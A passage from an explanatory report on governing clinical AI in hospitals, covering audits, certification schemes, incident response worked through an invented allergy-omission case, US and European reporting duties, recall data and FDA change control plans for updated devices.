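- **Error analysis.** The auditors read the false alarms and missed cases and look for common features. The hip fracture auditor noticed the abnormal bones this way, which prompted a further round of labelling to find every such case and calculate the error rate.
- **Subgroup testing.** The auditors compare results by age, sex and ethnicity, and also by features of the clinical task. One model for detecting a collapsed lung had an AUROC of 0.94 in patients with a chest drain and 0.77 in those without. A drain is a treatment for a collapsed lung, so the model had partly learned to recognise patients whom doctors had already diagnosed. A comparison by age and sex alone could easily have missed this.
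- **Adversarial testing.** The auditors change the inputs deliberately or look for difficult cases. Researchers who did this with a model for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays found that side markers and the position of the shoulders could mislead it.

Subgroup results are preliminary and need confirmation in a larger sample. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* recommends reporting ranking and calibration for each group, with its sample size, and setting a minimum performance level in advance. Only one of the studies it reviewed reported its results this way, and none had set a minimum.

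The auditors then recommend action. A developer can retrain the model, adjust its threshold or narrow its intended use. A hospital can add a human check, stop using the tool for some patients or withdraw it. For the hip fracture tool, the auditor called for further monitoring of deformed femurs, and for excluding them if the fault was confirmed. Exclusion works only if somebody can recognise the affected patients before the software reads the image. Liu and colleagues also worry that exclusion could create a two-tier service in which some groups get worse care. The audit ends with a report for developers and users, and a plan for the next audit.

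One central audit cannot replace local audits. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) deals with cases in which equally accurate models disagree about the same patient. Its score for a group's exposure to this problem ranged from 0.032 to 0.394 across 145 hospitals, so the paper recommends repeating the audit at every site.

### What published audits have changed

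The best-known audit in the field concerned software that selected American patients for extra help with managing their illnesses. Researchers led by Ziad Obermeyer found that it used the cost of care as a measure of need. Past barriers to care had kept spending on Black patients low, so the software gave them lower scores than equally ill white patients. *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation* reports a projection that correcting this would have raised the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. In response to the audit, the developer confirmed the problem on its own data and worked with the researchers on a version that predicted health as well as cost.

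An earlier audit could have caught the error. *AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity* argues that the developer and the health system should have checked before launch what the predicted cost measured and for whom, with an independent auditor overseeing them. It adds that people differ in how much they trust the service and whether they speak its language, so even a fair model can produce unequal enrolment, which only an audit after launch can show.

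Independent audits of clinical systems in use are rare, at least outside rich countries. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) counts fewer than 20 published audits and assessments of any kind of deployed AI across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean and much of Asia over ten years. One concerned Robot Laura, a Brazilian system that predicts when patients will deteriorate and had processed more than 8.6 million visits by 2021. The Inter-American Development Bank commissioned the audit from Eticas, the organisation behind the paper. The auditors found gaps in data protection and in how the system's output fitted into hospitals' decisions.

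Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that publication does more than regulation to make an audit lead to accountability. Eticas audited a Latin American system that scores 3.9 million children for welfare risks and delivered its report in March 2020, but the report was never released. A hospital that commissions an audit should agree beforehand who may publish the findings, who must respond to each one, and by when.

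### Internal, vendor-run and independent audits

| Auditor | Access | Expertise | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital staff | Local patients, records and working habits; usually not the code | Know the clinical task; may lack data scientists | May have chosen the tool or built it |
| Developer | The model, its training data and reports from other customers; needs the hospital's data to judge local results | Know the software best; know local care less well | Sells the product |
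| Independent auditor | Whatever the hospital and developer allow | Varies widely | Depends on who pays and who controls publication |

Even a well-funded auditor can fail without access to the system. Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that Amnesty International tried to audit a welfare system in the Indian state of Telangana but was refused access and could publish only its method and human rights findings. They also cite a survey in which only 37% of people who described themselves as working in algorithmic auditing had ever taken part in an audit.

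Liu and colleagues want developers and hospitals to audit together, which makes sense for most tools because each has information the other lacks. A joint audit is less convincing if a bad result would embarrass both. For tools that could cause death or lasting injury, an independent auditor is worth the extra cost, provided the fee does not depend on the findings.

### The dispute over assurance laboratories

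Assurance laboratories were supposed to make independent testing routine. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), founded in 2022, planned to have them assess AI products so that each hospital would not have to evaluate the products from scratch. Two senior health department officials sat on CHAI's board without a vote, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs*.

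Republicans in Congress objected that large companies could use the laboratories to shape rules in their own favour. In a letter to the department, four representatives warned of "regulatory capture" and stifled innovation (Healthcare IT News, *Republicans want changes from HHS on AI assurance labs*). In October 2025 the Trump administration's deputy health secretary, Jim O'Neill, and FDA commissioner, Marty Makary, wrote that the government would not make taxpayers fund assurance laboratories, and that CHAI should advise and educate instead of regulating (Washington Examiner, *Harnessing AI to make America healthy again*). Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr accused CHAI of trying to "build a regulatory cartel" (Moura, 2025, *Federal pushback on CHAI exposes rifts*).

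KFF Health News' *HHS Declares Coalition For Health AI Won’t Squeeze Out The Startups* notes CHAI's reply that its 3,000 members include startups and smaller providers. The members also include Microsoft, the Mayo Clinic and Duke Health. The worry about capture was reasonable, because a startup might have had to satisfy a laboratory connected to its larger competitors. Public money and a published test method could have reduced that risk, but the government rejected the money.

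The coalition has now scrapped the laboratories. DistilINFO, summarising Fierce Healthcare's reporting, describes their replacement as "Assurance Resource Providers", vetted companies that offer AI governance tools. It adds that industry executives complained that there was little public explanation. These companies may help a hospital organise its own checks, but that is different from having a neutral laboratory test a product. Even a good laboratory would have left some work to hospitals, such as choosing their own alert thresholds.

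### From guidance to a Joint Commission certificate

CHAI has had more success with standards for hospitals. It published guidance with the Joint Commission in September 2025. CHAI's more detailed playbooks followed in 2026, and within about a week the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. The table groups the headings of these documents by subject.

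| Subject | Guidance: seven elements | Playbooks: eight elements | Certification: five areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership | AI policies and governance structures | AI policy; organisational structure; resources | Governance |
| Data | Patient privacy and transparency; data security and use | Responsible data management and use | Effective data management |
| Risk | Risk and bias assessment | Risk and impact assessments | Risk and bias reduction |
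| Performance | Ongoing quality monitoring | Life-cycle management | Monitoring, evaluating and validating safety, effectiveness and responsible use |
| Safety events | Voluntary, blinded reporting | No separate heading | No separate heading |
| Suppliers | No separate heading | Third-party management | No separate heading |
| Staff | Education and training | Education, training and feedback | Transparency, education and training |

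The guidance sets few numerical requirements but gives some specific advice. The Joint Commission and CHAI recommend that a designated person with technical expertise lead the use of AI, that the hospital's board receive regular updates, and that patients be told, when appropriate, that AI directly affects their care. A hospital can use its existing quality and safety committees instead of creating a separate AI team.

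The Joint Commission certifies organisations and does not validate or certify individual AI products. A certified hospital may still run a poor sepsis alert, and a vendor cannot present a customer's certificate as evidence that its software works.

In August 2026, Hackensack Meridian Health in New Jersey became the first organisation to earn the certification (Hughes, 2026, *Hackensack Meridian Health first to earn Joint Commission’s responsible health AI certification*). The certification examines how a health system performs in the five areas above. Hackensack's medical informatics chief said the organisation had been refining its AI governance for years, so the certificate may mostly recognise work it had already done. Small hospitals will be a harder test of the scheme. *Can certification help solve healthcare’s AI governance gap?* (Olsen, 2026) reports that the Joint Commission designed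 it for small rural clinics as well as major health systems.

### Four other schemes

Hospitals will also see other certificates, often in a vendor's sales material. The table lists the usual intervals for each body's programmes, which could differ for AI.

| Scheme | Who undergoes assessment | Against what | Assessor | How often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Commission | American hospitals and health systems | The five areas above | Joint Commission | Usually every two years |
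| URAC | Developers and users of health care AI | Standards for life-cycle management, risk, monitoring and transparency | URAC | Usually every three years |
| American College of Radiology | Radiology facilities | Governance, security, integration, local testing, training and monitoring | The college | Not settled; pilots begin in early 2027 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Any organisation that develops or uses AI | An international standard for managing AI | An independent certification body | Usually every three years, with yearly checks |
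| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Nobody | Voluntary guidance on governing, mapping, measuring and managing risk | The organisation itself, if it wishes | Whenever it chooses |

URAC, an independent accreditor, launched its accreditation scheme for health care AI in 2025. Pennic (2026) reports in *URAC Awards First Health Care Artificial Intelligence Accreditations* that none of the first three holders is a hospital. Guidehealth makes software for managing the health of large groups of patients, SandsRx uses AI in a specialty pharmacy, and RediMinds is an AI consultancy that also supports dispute resolution. The accreditation process led RediMinds to write formal rules on unapproved AI and restrict what employees may enter into public chatbots. Hospitals have the same problem with staff who use personal chatbot accounts.

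The American College of Radiology announced its accreditation programme on 1 December 2026, with ten pilot sites due to start in early 2027. It covers FDA-regulated imaging AI and some tools that the FDA does not regulate, according to *ACR Creates Radiology Facility AI Accreditation Program* (Imaging Technology News, 2026). The programme builds on a practice standard that the college's council approved earlier in the year, and follows a 2024 recognition scheme in which radiology practices attested to their own compliance (American College of Radiology, 2024). Outside assessment is an improvement on self-declaration. The new programme also checks whether a facility tests each product locally before use, so it assesses the tools' performance more directly than a review of policies would.

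ISO/IEC 42001 is the broadest standard and the least informative about care. Galdon Clavell and Magaard point out that it certifies an organisation's processes and documents, not how any deployed system behaves. Net Health (2026), which sells software to health care providers, announced its certificate in June. A hospital still needs test results for the product, as it does when a company holds an ISO 13485 certificate.

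The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, does not issue certificates for its framework. The Joint Commission reviewed the framework when preparing the 2025 guidance, so a hospital that follows the guidance is using some of the same ideas. A vendor that describes itself as "aligned with NIST" is giving its own opinion unless someone else has checked the claim.

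### Whether certificates make care safer

The main objection to these certificates is that they attest to procedures, and nobody has shown that they reduce harm to patients. A hospital could satisfy an assessor with its committee, inventory and monitoring plan while using a hip fracture tool that fails on abnormal bones. A certificate could also falsely reassure managers who treat it as a substitute for testing. Most of the schemes are too new for anyone to have measured their effects, so the lack of evidence does not show that they fail, but without that evidence nobody can justifiably advertise them as proof of safer care.

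The case for certification is strongest for hospitals that have no AI specialists. They may not know to ask for a baseline or to name someone to receive update notices. A shared minimum standard gives them a list to work from and a reason to ask vendors for information. Large hospitals can write their own rules and may learn less from certification. They may also pay for it several times over if the Joint Commission, a radiology accreditor and others all ask for similar documents.

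On balance, a minimum standard is worth having, but assessors should check how hospitals apply it to the tools they use. They could pick one high-risk system at random from a hospital's inventory, then ask to see its local test results and ask when it last crossed a threshold and how staff responded. A hospital with only written policies would struggle to answer.

Measuring the effect on patients will take more care. Well-organised hospitals tend to apply first, so a simple comparison of certified and uncertified hospitals would overstate the benefit of certification. The radiology pilots allow a better comparison. The college could record how long each site takes to notice a failed algorithm before and after it prepares for accreditation. If sites began preparing at different times, in random order, later sites could serve as a comparison for earlier ones. Ten sites are too few to detect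 a change in deaths or serious injuries, but they might be enough to show whether accreditation helps staff find faults sooner.

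## Responding to incidents and reporting them

Finding a fault sooner helps patients only if someone acts on it. The most urgent faults are those that lead to incidents, meaning events in which a system harmed a patient, contributed to harm or could have done so. A drafted note that omits a penicillin allergy is an incident even if a pharmacist catches the omission, because another pharmacist might miss it.

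### Why staff miss AI incidents

In 2026 ECRI, an American nonprofit that investigates problems with medical technology, published a survey of 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. Over the previous year, 31% had encountered an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine percent reported that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The sample is small, and the 9% is a share of respondents rather than of AI outputs, so the survey does not show how often AI goes wrong. The 35% who were unsure are a greater worry, because most respondents are responsible for knowing about such errors.

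One reason for the uncertainty is that an AI error can look like a clinician's. When a doctor signs an AI-drafted note, it enters the record as an ordinary note under the doctor's name, so a colleague who finds an allergy missing will probably assume that the doctor forgot to ask. *Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts* (Brady, 2026) also describes mistakes in AI-written documentation as hard to detect. ECRI's *Navigating the AI Diagnostic Dilemma* recommends documenting when AI informs a diagnosis, and a label on drafted notes would likewise show that AI was involved.

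Staff can also blame the AI for errors caused by people or faulty inputs. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a patient whose HeartFlow analysis, a software assessment of blood flow to the heart, wrongly came back negative. The company traced the error to one of its analysts. The FDA's August 2026 newsletter on device problems includes a report from a hospital whose new bedside monitors, numbering more than 400, could send old heart rate and oxygen readings, possibly from a different patient, to a patient's record. The monitors were not AI, but an AI sepsis score that used those readings would be wrong, and the hospital might spend weeks looking for a fault in the model.

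Sometimes investigators cannot reconstruct an incident because the hospital did not store the AI tool's output. For example, if the software keeps only the signed note, they cannot tell whether the tool omitted an allergy or the doctor deleted it.

Other failures, such as poor calibration, cannot be seen in any single case. In an example from Babic and colleagues, a tool gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease, but only 30 have it. A doctor who saw just one of those patients would have nothing to report. Doctors may also ignore a tool they find useless without reporting it, so neither the developer nor the regulator hears about the problem.

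### A response worked through: the missing allergies

In this invented example, a hospital has a tool that drafts 400 notes a day from recorded consultations. In 5% of consultations, or 20 a day, the patient mentions a drug allergy that is not yet in the record. The vendor then installs an update that it describes as a formatting change, and the tool starts to leave out 60% of these allergies.

#### Noticing, logging and judging severity

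On the ninth day, a pharmacist phones a patient about a penicillin prescription. The patient says she told her doctor the week before that penicillin had once made her throat swell, but the note lists no allergies. The pharmacist files an incident report. The form has a question about whether AI was involved, and "unsure" is an allowed answer, so the report also goes to the data scientist who monitors the tool.

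The data scientist logs the model version, the time, the transcript, the original draft and the signed note. The allergy is in the transcript but not in the draft, so the doctor did not delete it. Before anyone changes the software, the data scientist also copies the logs of every note since the update, because the vendor deletes transcripts after 30 days.

The hospital should judge severity by the worst harm the fault could plausibly cause and by how many patients it may have affected. This patient was unharmed, but penicillin can kill someone with a severe allergy, and the same version had drafted every note for nine days. A sensible monitoring plan would set the trigger threshold for such a fault at one confirmed case.

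#### Switching off and falling back

Marcus Schabacker, ECRI's president, wants hospitals to decide who has the authority to intervene before a tool is introduced. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) divides that authority into three parts: who can override the tool immediately, who can suspend it across a unit, and who can declare it safe to restart. In the invented hospital, any doctor can stop using the tool for their own patients, and the manager on duty can suspend it everywhere. Only the governance committee can restart it, after authorising the corrected version.

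The manager switches the tool off and phones the vendor the same afternoon, since other hospitals may have the same version. She could keep it running and tell doctors to add allergies themselves, which would avoid disrupting the clinics, but that relies on the same check that has just failed, and nobody knows yet what else the update damaged.

Doctors now type their notes into a template that they cannot sign until they fill in the allergy field. This takes longer, so the hospital books fewer patients for the first few days. The right fallback depends on the tool. For a sepsis alert, nurses could return to an early warning score calculated by hand from routine observations. Hospitals should rehearse the fallback, because staff who joined after the tool arrived may never have worked without it.

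#### Tracing the affected patients

The hospital uses the version number and dates to list 3,600 notes. Staff search the transcripts for words such as "allergy", "reaction" and "rash", read the passages they find, and compare them with the drafts and signed notes.

| Step in the search (invented) | Notes |
|---|---|
| Drafted by the new version | 3,600 |
| Transcript mentions an allergy or reaction | 420 |
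| Patient reported an allergy not yet in the record | 180 |
| Draft omitted it | 108 |
| Signed note still omitted it | 68 |
| Patient has since received a prescription for the drug or a related one | 4 |

Doctors had caught and restored 40 of the 108 missing allergies in their review, just over a third. Reading the 420 notes at two minutes each takes 14 hours. Staff should therefore start with patients who have had a new prescription since their visit, because the four patients at greatest risk are among them.

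A word search can miss an allergy that a patient described in unusual terms. To check for this, staff read a random 300 of the other 3,180 transcripts and find no further omissions. With 95% confidence, the true omission rate among those transcripts is below about 1%, so there could still be up to 32 affected notes. The hospital should probably read the rest, because a missed allergy can be fatal and the reading would take one person a few weeks.

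If the hospital had not kept the transcripts, it would have had to contact all the patients and ask about their allergies again.

#### Finding the cause

The data scientist runs 50 saved consultations, each with a new allergy, through both versions. The old version keeps 49 of the allergies and the new one keeps 20, which confirms that the update caused the problem. The vendor finds that the language model has a new instruction to take allergies from the patient's existing record, so it often ignores those mentioned only in conversation.

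The investigation should also establish why nobody caught the fault earlier. The vendor's test cases included only patients whose allergies were already on record. The hospital did not repeat its own tests, because the notice mentioned only formatting. Doctors checked the text on the screen, where an omission is hard to see. If the vendor corrects only the instruction, the next faulty update could reach patients in the same way.

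#### Telling people and changing the tests

Staff phone the four patients with risky prescriptions on the day they identify them, and the other 64 over the following days. They explain that an AI tool left out the patient's allergy, confirm the details and correct the record. In England, a statutory duty of candour requires hospitals to tell patients about incidents that have caused, or could still cause, moderate or more serious harm, and to apologise. The hospital in this example should tell all 68 patients even if the law doesn't require it, because it needs their help to correct the records.

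Doctors need to know the same day which of their signed notes may be wrong. The pharmacist who reported the problem should hear what the investigation found, because people who never get an answer tend to stop reporting.

Finally, the hospital adds the missed allergies, without patients' names, to the cases it uses to test every new version. It also starts counting the new allergies in each day's drafts. If it had done this before the update, it would have seen the count fall from about 20 to about 8 on the first day. A count of 8 or fewer would occur by chance about once in 480 days, so the hospital could have started looking for the fault within a day or two.

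### Who must report, to whom and by when

Developers have the main legal duties to report incidents. The table gives the deadlines, which normally run from the day the organisation becomes aware of the event.

| Who reports | What | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| American hospital | Death that a device may have caused or contributed to | FDA and developer | 10 working days |
| American hospital | Serious injury of the same kind | Developer, or the FDA if the developer is unknown | 10 working days |
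| Developer, United States | Death, serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause either if it recurred | FDA | 30 calendar days; 5 working days if urgent action is needed to protect public health |
| Developer, EU device law | Serious incident | National authority | 15 days; 10 for a death or an unexpected serious decline in health; 2 for a serious public health threat |
| Developer, EU AI Act | For medical devices, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | National authority | 15 days; 2 if the breach is widespread |
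| Developer, Great Britain | Serious incident | MHRA | 15, 10 or 2 days, as in EU device law |

American hospitals must also send the FDA an annual summary of their reports by 1 January. The FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* says that hospitals need not report malfunctions, even those likely to cause death or serious injury if they happened again. They may do so voluntarily through the agency's MedWatch programme. A developer must report such a malfunction once it learns of it, so the system depends on hospitals telling developers about near misses that the law does not require them to mention.

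These FDA duties do not apply to software outside device law. If the allergy tool is not a device, the hospital does not have to tell the FDA even if a patient dies. In summer 2026, the FDA asked for comments on how the software that Congress excluded from device law affects patient safety, for a report due that year.

European device law's definition of a serious incident includes a fault that might have led to death or a serious decline in health. The law also requires developers to report a statistically significant rise in less serious incidents if the rise could change the balance of benefit and risk. This duty, called trend reporting, suits AI better than case-by-case reporting because it can reveal harm that shows only across many patients. But it works only if somebody counts the less serious incidents, and EU law mainly encourages hospitals and clinicians to report, although some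 member states, including Germany and France, require them to.

The AI Act's duty to report serious incidents will cover medical devices from August 2028, when the high-risk rules start to apply to them. For devices, the duty is limited to breaches of fundamental rights, such as unlawful discrimination, because device law already covers injuries. Hospitals that identify a serious incident will have to inform the developer immediately, and then the authorities.

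In the United Kingdom, staff and patients can report a suspected device problem to the MHRA through its Yellow Card scheme. NHS organisations in England also record patient safety events in a national database, Learn from Patient Safety Events, which accepts incidents whether or not the software involved is a device. The allergy case would belong in that database and in the hospital's DCB0160 hazard log.

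Patient Safety Organizations, which collect and analyse safety reports under a 2005 federal law, are one of two main confidential channels for American hospitals. The law generally protects what hospitals prepare for these organisations from use in lawsuits, but it does not protect the original medical records or replace compulsory reports. The Joint Commission and CHAI advise hospitals to treat AI incidents like other safety events, record them internally and, where appropriate, send details without patients' identities to one of these organisations.

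The other channel is ECRI's Problem Reporting Network, which dates from 1972 and is free to use. In August 2026 ECRI extended it explicitly to errors, malfunctions and near misses involving AI. ECRI's clinicians and engineers investigate each report and tell the sender what they found. If they identify a wider risk, ECRI issues a hazard report to developers, hospitals and regulators. Schabacker said the network had begun to receive AI reports by November. According to Health Data Management, he also announced an FDA contract to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices in real use, but gave no timetable and named no participating hospitals.

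### What the American counts show

#### Adverse event reports

The FDA has long published device reports in a database called MAUDE. Babic and colleagues matched 823 AI devices to 943 reports filed between 2010 and 2023. Two products accounted for 594 of the reports: a laboratory system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor that works with a phone app. The researchers warn against concluding that these products are unsafe, because their makers may be more diligent about reporting.

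The categories in the database were often misleading. Developers had classified two of the 943 events as deaths, but the reports gave no indication that the glucose monitor had caused either. Many of the monitor's reported malfunctions were users' mistakes, such as using expired test strips. A remote monitoring platform had only two reports, but in both cases it had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people. Every report lacked the location of the event, and 32% lacked its date, compared with 22% for medical devices in general.

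Reuters more recently counted at least 1,401 reports filed between 2021 and October 2025 about products on the FDA's list of AI devices (Tuoi Tre News, *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, 2026). At least 115 mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. The others could still involve AI, since a person who sees only a wrong result may not know what caused it.

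The most serious allegations concerned TruDi, a navigation system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. The FDA received eight reports about it in the roughly three years before the developer added AI in 2021, and at least 100 in about four years afterwards. According to the later reports, at least ten people were injured. Two patients who had strokes have sued, alleging that the AI contributed. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns the product, says there is no credible evidence of a causal link.

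The rise justifies an investigation but does not show that AI made the operations more dangerous. Surgeons may have used TruDi far more often after 2021, and publicity may have prompted more reports. FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* cautions against using the data to calculate how often events happen, to follow changes over time or to compare devices. Many events go unreported, nobody has verified that the device caused each reported event, and the database does not record how often each device is used.

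A lack of reports is equally hard to interpret. *Is post-market surveillance of AI devices working?*, by the consultancy Hardian Health, found 244 stand-alone AI products, including tools for detecting cancer and fractures, in categories with no reports or recalls. Hardian considers under-reporting a much more likely explanation than perfect safety or a complete lack of use. This is persuasive, because even a good cancer detection tool misses some cancers, but developers may not regard a miss as a malfunction if it falls within their declared error rate. HeartFlow's category had 137 reports, which Hardian attributes largely to the company's regular review of its own results. A hospital comparing two products should therefore ask how each developer looks for errors before comparing the number of reports.

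#### Recalls

In the United States, a recall can mean correcting a product, such as with a software fix, as well as removing it from use. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that 60 of 950 AI devices (6.3%) had been recalled by November 2024. They counted 182 recall events, treating a recall that covered three devices as three events. Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of them. About 43% of the events came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all devices cleared through the 510(k) route.

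*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found fewer recalls, with 43 of 903 devices (4.8%) recalled by August 2024, a median of 458 days after authorisation. It also found 179 European safety notices concerning 39 of the devices. The recall rate was 12% for products that combined software with hardware and 2% for stand-alone software, so these figures partly reflect ordinary equipment faults.

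AI devices do not seem to be recalled unusually often overall. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that 5.8% of AI devices cleared up to July 2023 had been recalled and 5.2% had reported adverse events, both lower than the rates for other 510(k) devices. This is compatible with Lee and colleagues' result, since recalls can be relatively rare and still come early. But developers can also correct software through routine updates that are not labeled recalls, and Lee and colleagues could not count those.

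The evidence that better testing prevents recalls is weaker than the two recall studies' summaries suggest. Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation as for devices with it. Ren and colleagues estimated that the risk was 39% higher when information about clinical studies was missing, but plausible values ranged from 16% lower to 3.5 times as high. Neither study can rule out that untested devices differ from tested ones in other ways.

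In Ren and colleagues' data, 22 of the 43 recalled devices had no matching report in MAUDE and no European safety notice. The researchers matched records by product and company name, so they may have missed some, but a hospital that waited for public reports would probably have had no warning of many of these recalls.

### Confidential or public reporting

The Joint Commission and CHAI favour voluntary, "blinded" reporting, in which an independent body shares what it learns without identifying the hospital. They argue that this spreads lessons without adding a regulatory burden that could hold back innovation. It also addresses fear of blame, since a doctor who signed a note that omitted an allergy has good reason not to report the error if the report will name her. ECRI's *AI Use in Diagnostic Care, Rural Care Access* lists a culture of blame and the failure to recognise and report harm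 among its ten main patient safety concerns for 2026.

Public reports can also be used in lawsuits. In March 2026 the FDA launched a single system for adverse event reports, which publishes them in real time and was due to replace MAUDE by the end of May. Reed Smith's *FDA AEMS* warns companies that the system gives plaintiffs' experts a new way to use the data. Developers might respond by reporting as little as the law allows, although patients with a genuine claim would welcome the access.

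Supporters of compulsory public reporting can point out that voluntary schemes depend on the goodwill of hospitals and developers, which have an interest in keeping incidents quiet. Reuters could investigate the TruDi navigation system because the reports about it were public. If those reports had gone only to a confidential body, a surgeon choosing a navigation system might never have heard of them.

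*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) offers some evidence that organisations rarely detect or report their own failures. Of 480 publicly known AI incidents across all sectors, internal monitoring had detected only 24, or 5%. Among the incidents serious enough to fall under the AI Act's reporting article, 83% had no public evidence of a report. Both figures probably exaggerate the problem, because the researchers identified monitoring and reports largely by searching incident records for keywords. Those records seldom include failures that an organisation finds and fixes privately, and a confidential report would leave no public trace.

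Mandatory and confidential reporting can work together because they suit different events. American aviation has long combined them. Airlines must report accidents, while pilots can report near misses confidentially to a system run by NASA. For clinical AI, deaths and serious injuries should be reported to a regulator and made public, with patients' identities removed, whether or not the software is legally a device. Near misses are much more numerous, and reporting them depends on staff being willing to admit mistakes, so confidential channels suit them better. ECRI's hazard reports show that a confidential channel can still warn the public about a product.

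Neither approach would find a tool that has become slightly worse for thousands of patients, because nobody would have a specific event to report. Babic and colleagues propose that developers also update the FDA every quarter on performance and on significant changes in training data and conditions of use. Those updates should include how often hospitals used each product. Regulators could then tell whether 100 reports about a surgical system came from a thousand operations or a million.

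## Updating, replacing and retiring a system

In the hypothetical allergy case, the fault came with a routine update that the hospital's earlier tests did not cover. According to *AEGIS*, most AI devices on the market are locked, meaning they do not keep learning between releases. Developers therefore change them in distinct versions, and a hospital can test each version before relying on it.

### Better on average, worse for some patients

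Suppose 100 of the invented hospital's 1,000 yearly sepsis cases are in cancer patients. The developer retrains the alert on newer records, few of them from cancer patients.

| Sepsis cases per year (invented) | Old version catches | New version catches |
|---|---|---|
| 900 in other patients | 720 (80%) | 765 (85%) |
| 100 in cancer patients | 80 (80%) | 60 (60%) |
| All 1,000 | 800 (80%) | 825 (82.5%) |

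The new version catches 25 more cases a year, but it misses 40 cancer patients instead of 20. It would still meet a target for overall sensitivity. If separate tests of cancer patients revealed the problem, the hospital could keep the old version for them, provided the developer still supports it, or lower their alert threshold and accept more false alarms.

### The FDA's predetermined change control plans

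A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets a developer make planned changes to a device without the new submission that a significant change ordinarily needs. The developer describes the future changes in its application, and the FDA authorises the plan together with the device. The first plans appeared as early as 2020, according to Covington, and Congress gave them a statutory basis in December 2022.

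The FDA finalised its guidance on predetermined change control plans for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. The current edition, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan include a description of the changes, the method for making and testing them, and an assessment of their impact. The 2024 edition has the same three parts.

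The description should cover a limited number of specific changes that the developer can test. Suitable changes include retraining on new data to improve accuracy, accepting images from other makes of scanner, and improving performance in a subgroup of the intended patients. The developer also states how often it expects to make changes, whether software will make them automatically, and whether every hospital will get the same version. A plan can allow local versions, so two hospitals with the same product may run different models.

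The method, which the FDA calls the modification protocol, covers data, retraining, testing and release. The developer sets the pass marks in advance and keeps test data separate from training data. It compares each new version with both the original and the previous version, because several small declines could otherwise add up to a large one unnoticed. The protocol should also require the developer to record any failure it cannot resolve and not to release that change.

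In the impact assessment, the developer weighs the benefits and risks of each change separately, including the risk of bias. It then considers how the changes affect one another and their combined effect.

The label should tell users that the device has an authorised plan and that updates may alter its performance, inputs or use. After an update, the developer adds to the label the device's current performance, the data behind the change and how it made the change. The label should not describe improvements that the user's version lacks.

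A developer generally needs a new application to make a significant change that its plan does not list, or to make a listed change in a way the plan does not describe. In one FDA example, a plan allows a developer to retrain ventilator software for a particular group of patients, but the developer must apply again because it has to use a different reference standard from the one in its protocol. Changing the plan itself usually requires an application too. If a developer departs from its plan, the FDA will generally consider the device adulterated and misbranded, and federal law prohibits selling such a device across state lines.

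#### One change that fits a plan and one that does not

Another FDA example concerns intensive care software that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. The plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, provided that sensitivity stays within a fixed margin of the original. The FDA leaves the values open. With invented figures, the margin is 3 percentage points, and the developer tests the original and retrained versions on the same 1,000 episodes of instability.

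The old version detects 900 episodes and the new one 890. The new version misses 30 that the old one caught and catches 20 that the old one missed, so sensitivity has fallen by 1 point. The uncertainty depends on the 50 episodes on which the versions disagree:

1.96 × √50 ÷ 1,000 ≈ 0.014, or 1.4 percentage points either way.

The true fall in sensitivity is therefore unlikely to exceed 2.4 points, which is within the margin. If false alarms have also fallen significantly, the developer can update the label, inform users and release the new version. With only 200 episodes and the same proportions, the uncertainty would be 3.1 points either way, and the true fall could be as large as 4.1 points. The new version would then fail the test, although its measured sensitivity would be the same.

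Suppose the developer finds that a retrained model can also predict instability before it begins, and wants to advertise this. The plan covers only detection and includes no method for testing predictions, so the developer needs a new application even if the predictions are accurate. Clinicians might well act differently on a forecast than on an alarm, and the FDA has not reviewed that use.

#### A real update

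Fibresolve, made by IMVARIA, helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs, from CT scans. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes an update the company made under its plan. Version 2 adds a second model that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If those details are missing, the software uses version 1.

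The researchers, some of whom work for IMVARIA, ran both versions on scans of the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. Sensitivity rose from 41.0% to 44.6% and specificity from 86.6% to 88.0%. The versions disagreed on only ten patients, and the published percentages imply that version 2 corrected eight of version 1's errors and made two new ones. That difference is too small to establish that version 2 is better, but the plan required only that it be no worse.

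"No worse" meant that the data had to rule out a fall of more than 10 percentage points in the share of cases found. That margin is generous for a tool that finds 41% of cases, since a fall of 9 points would mean missing more than a fifth of the cases it now finds. Both versions found only 11.8% of cases among patients with well-preserved lung capacity, so the update did not help the people whose disease is hardest to recognise. Hospitals buying a device with a plan should ask what margin the plan sets, because it limits how much worse a later version may be.

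#### How many devices have a plan

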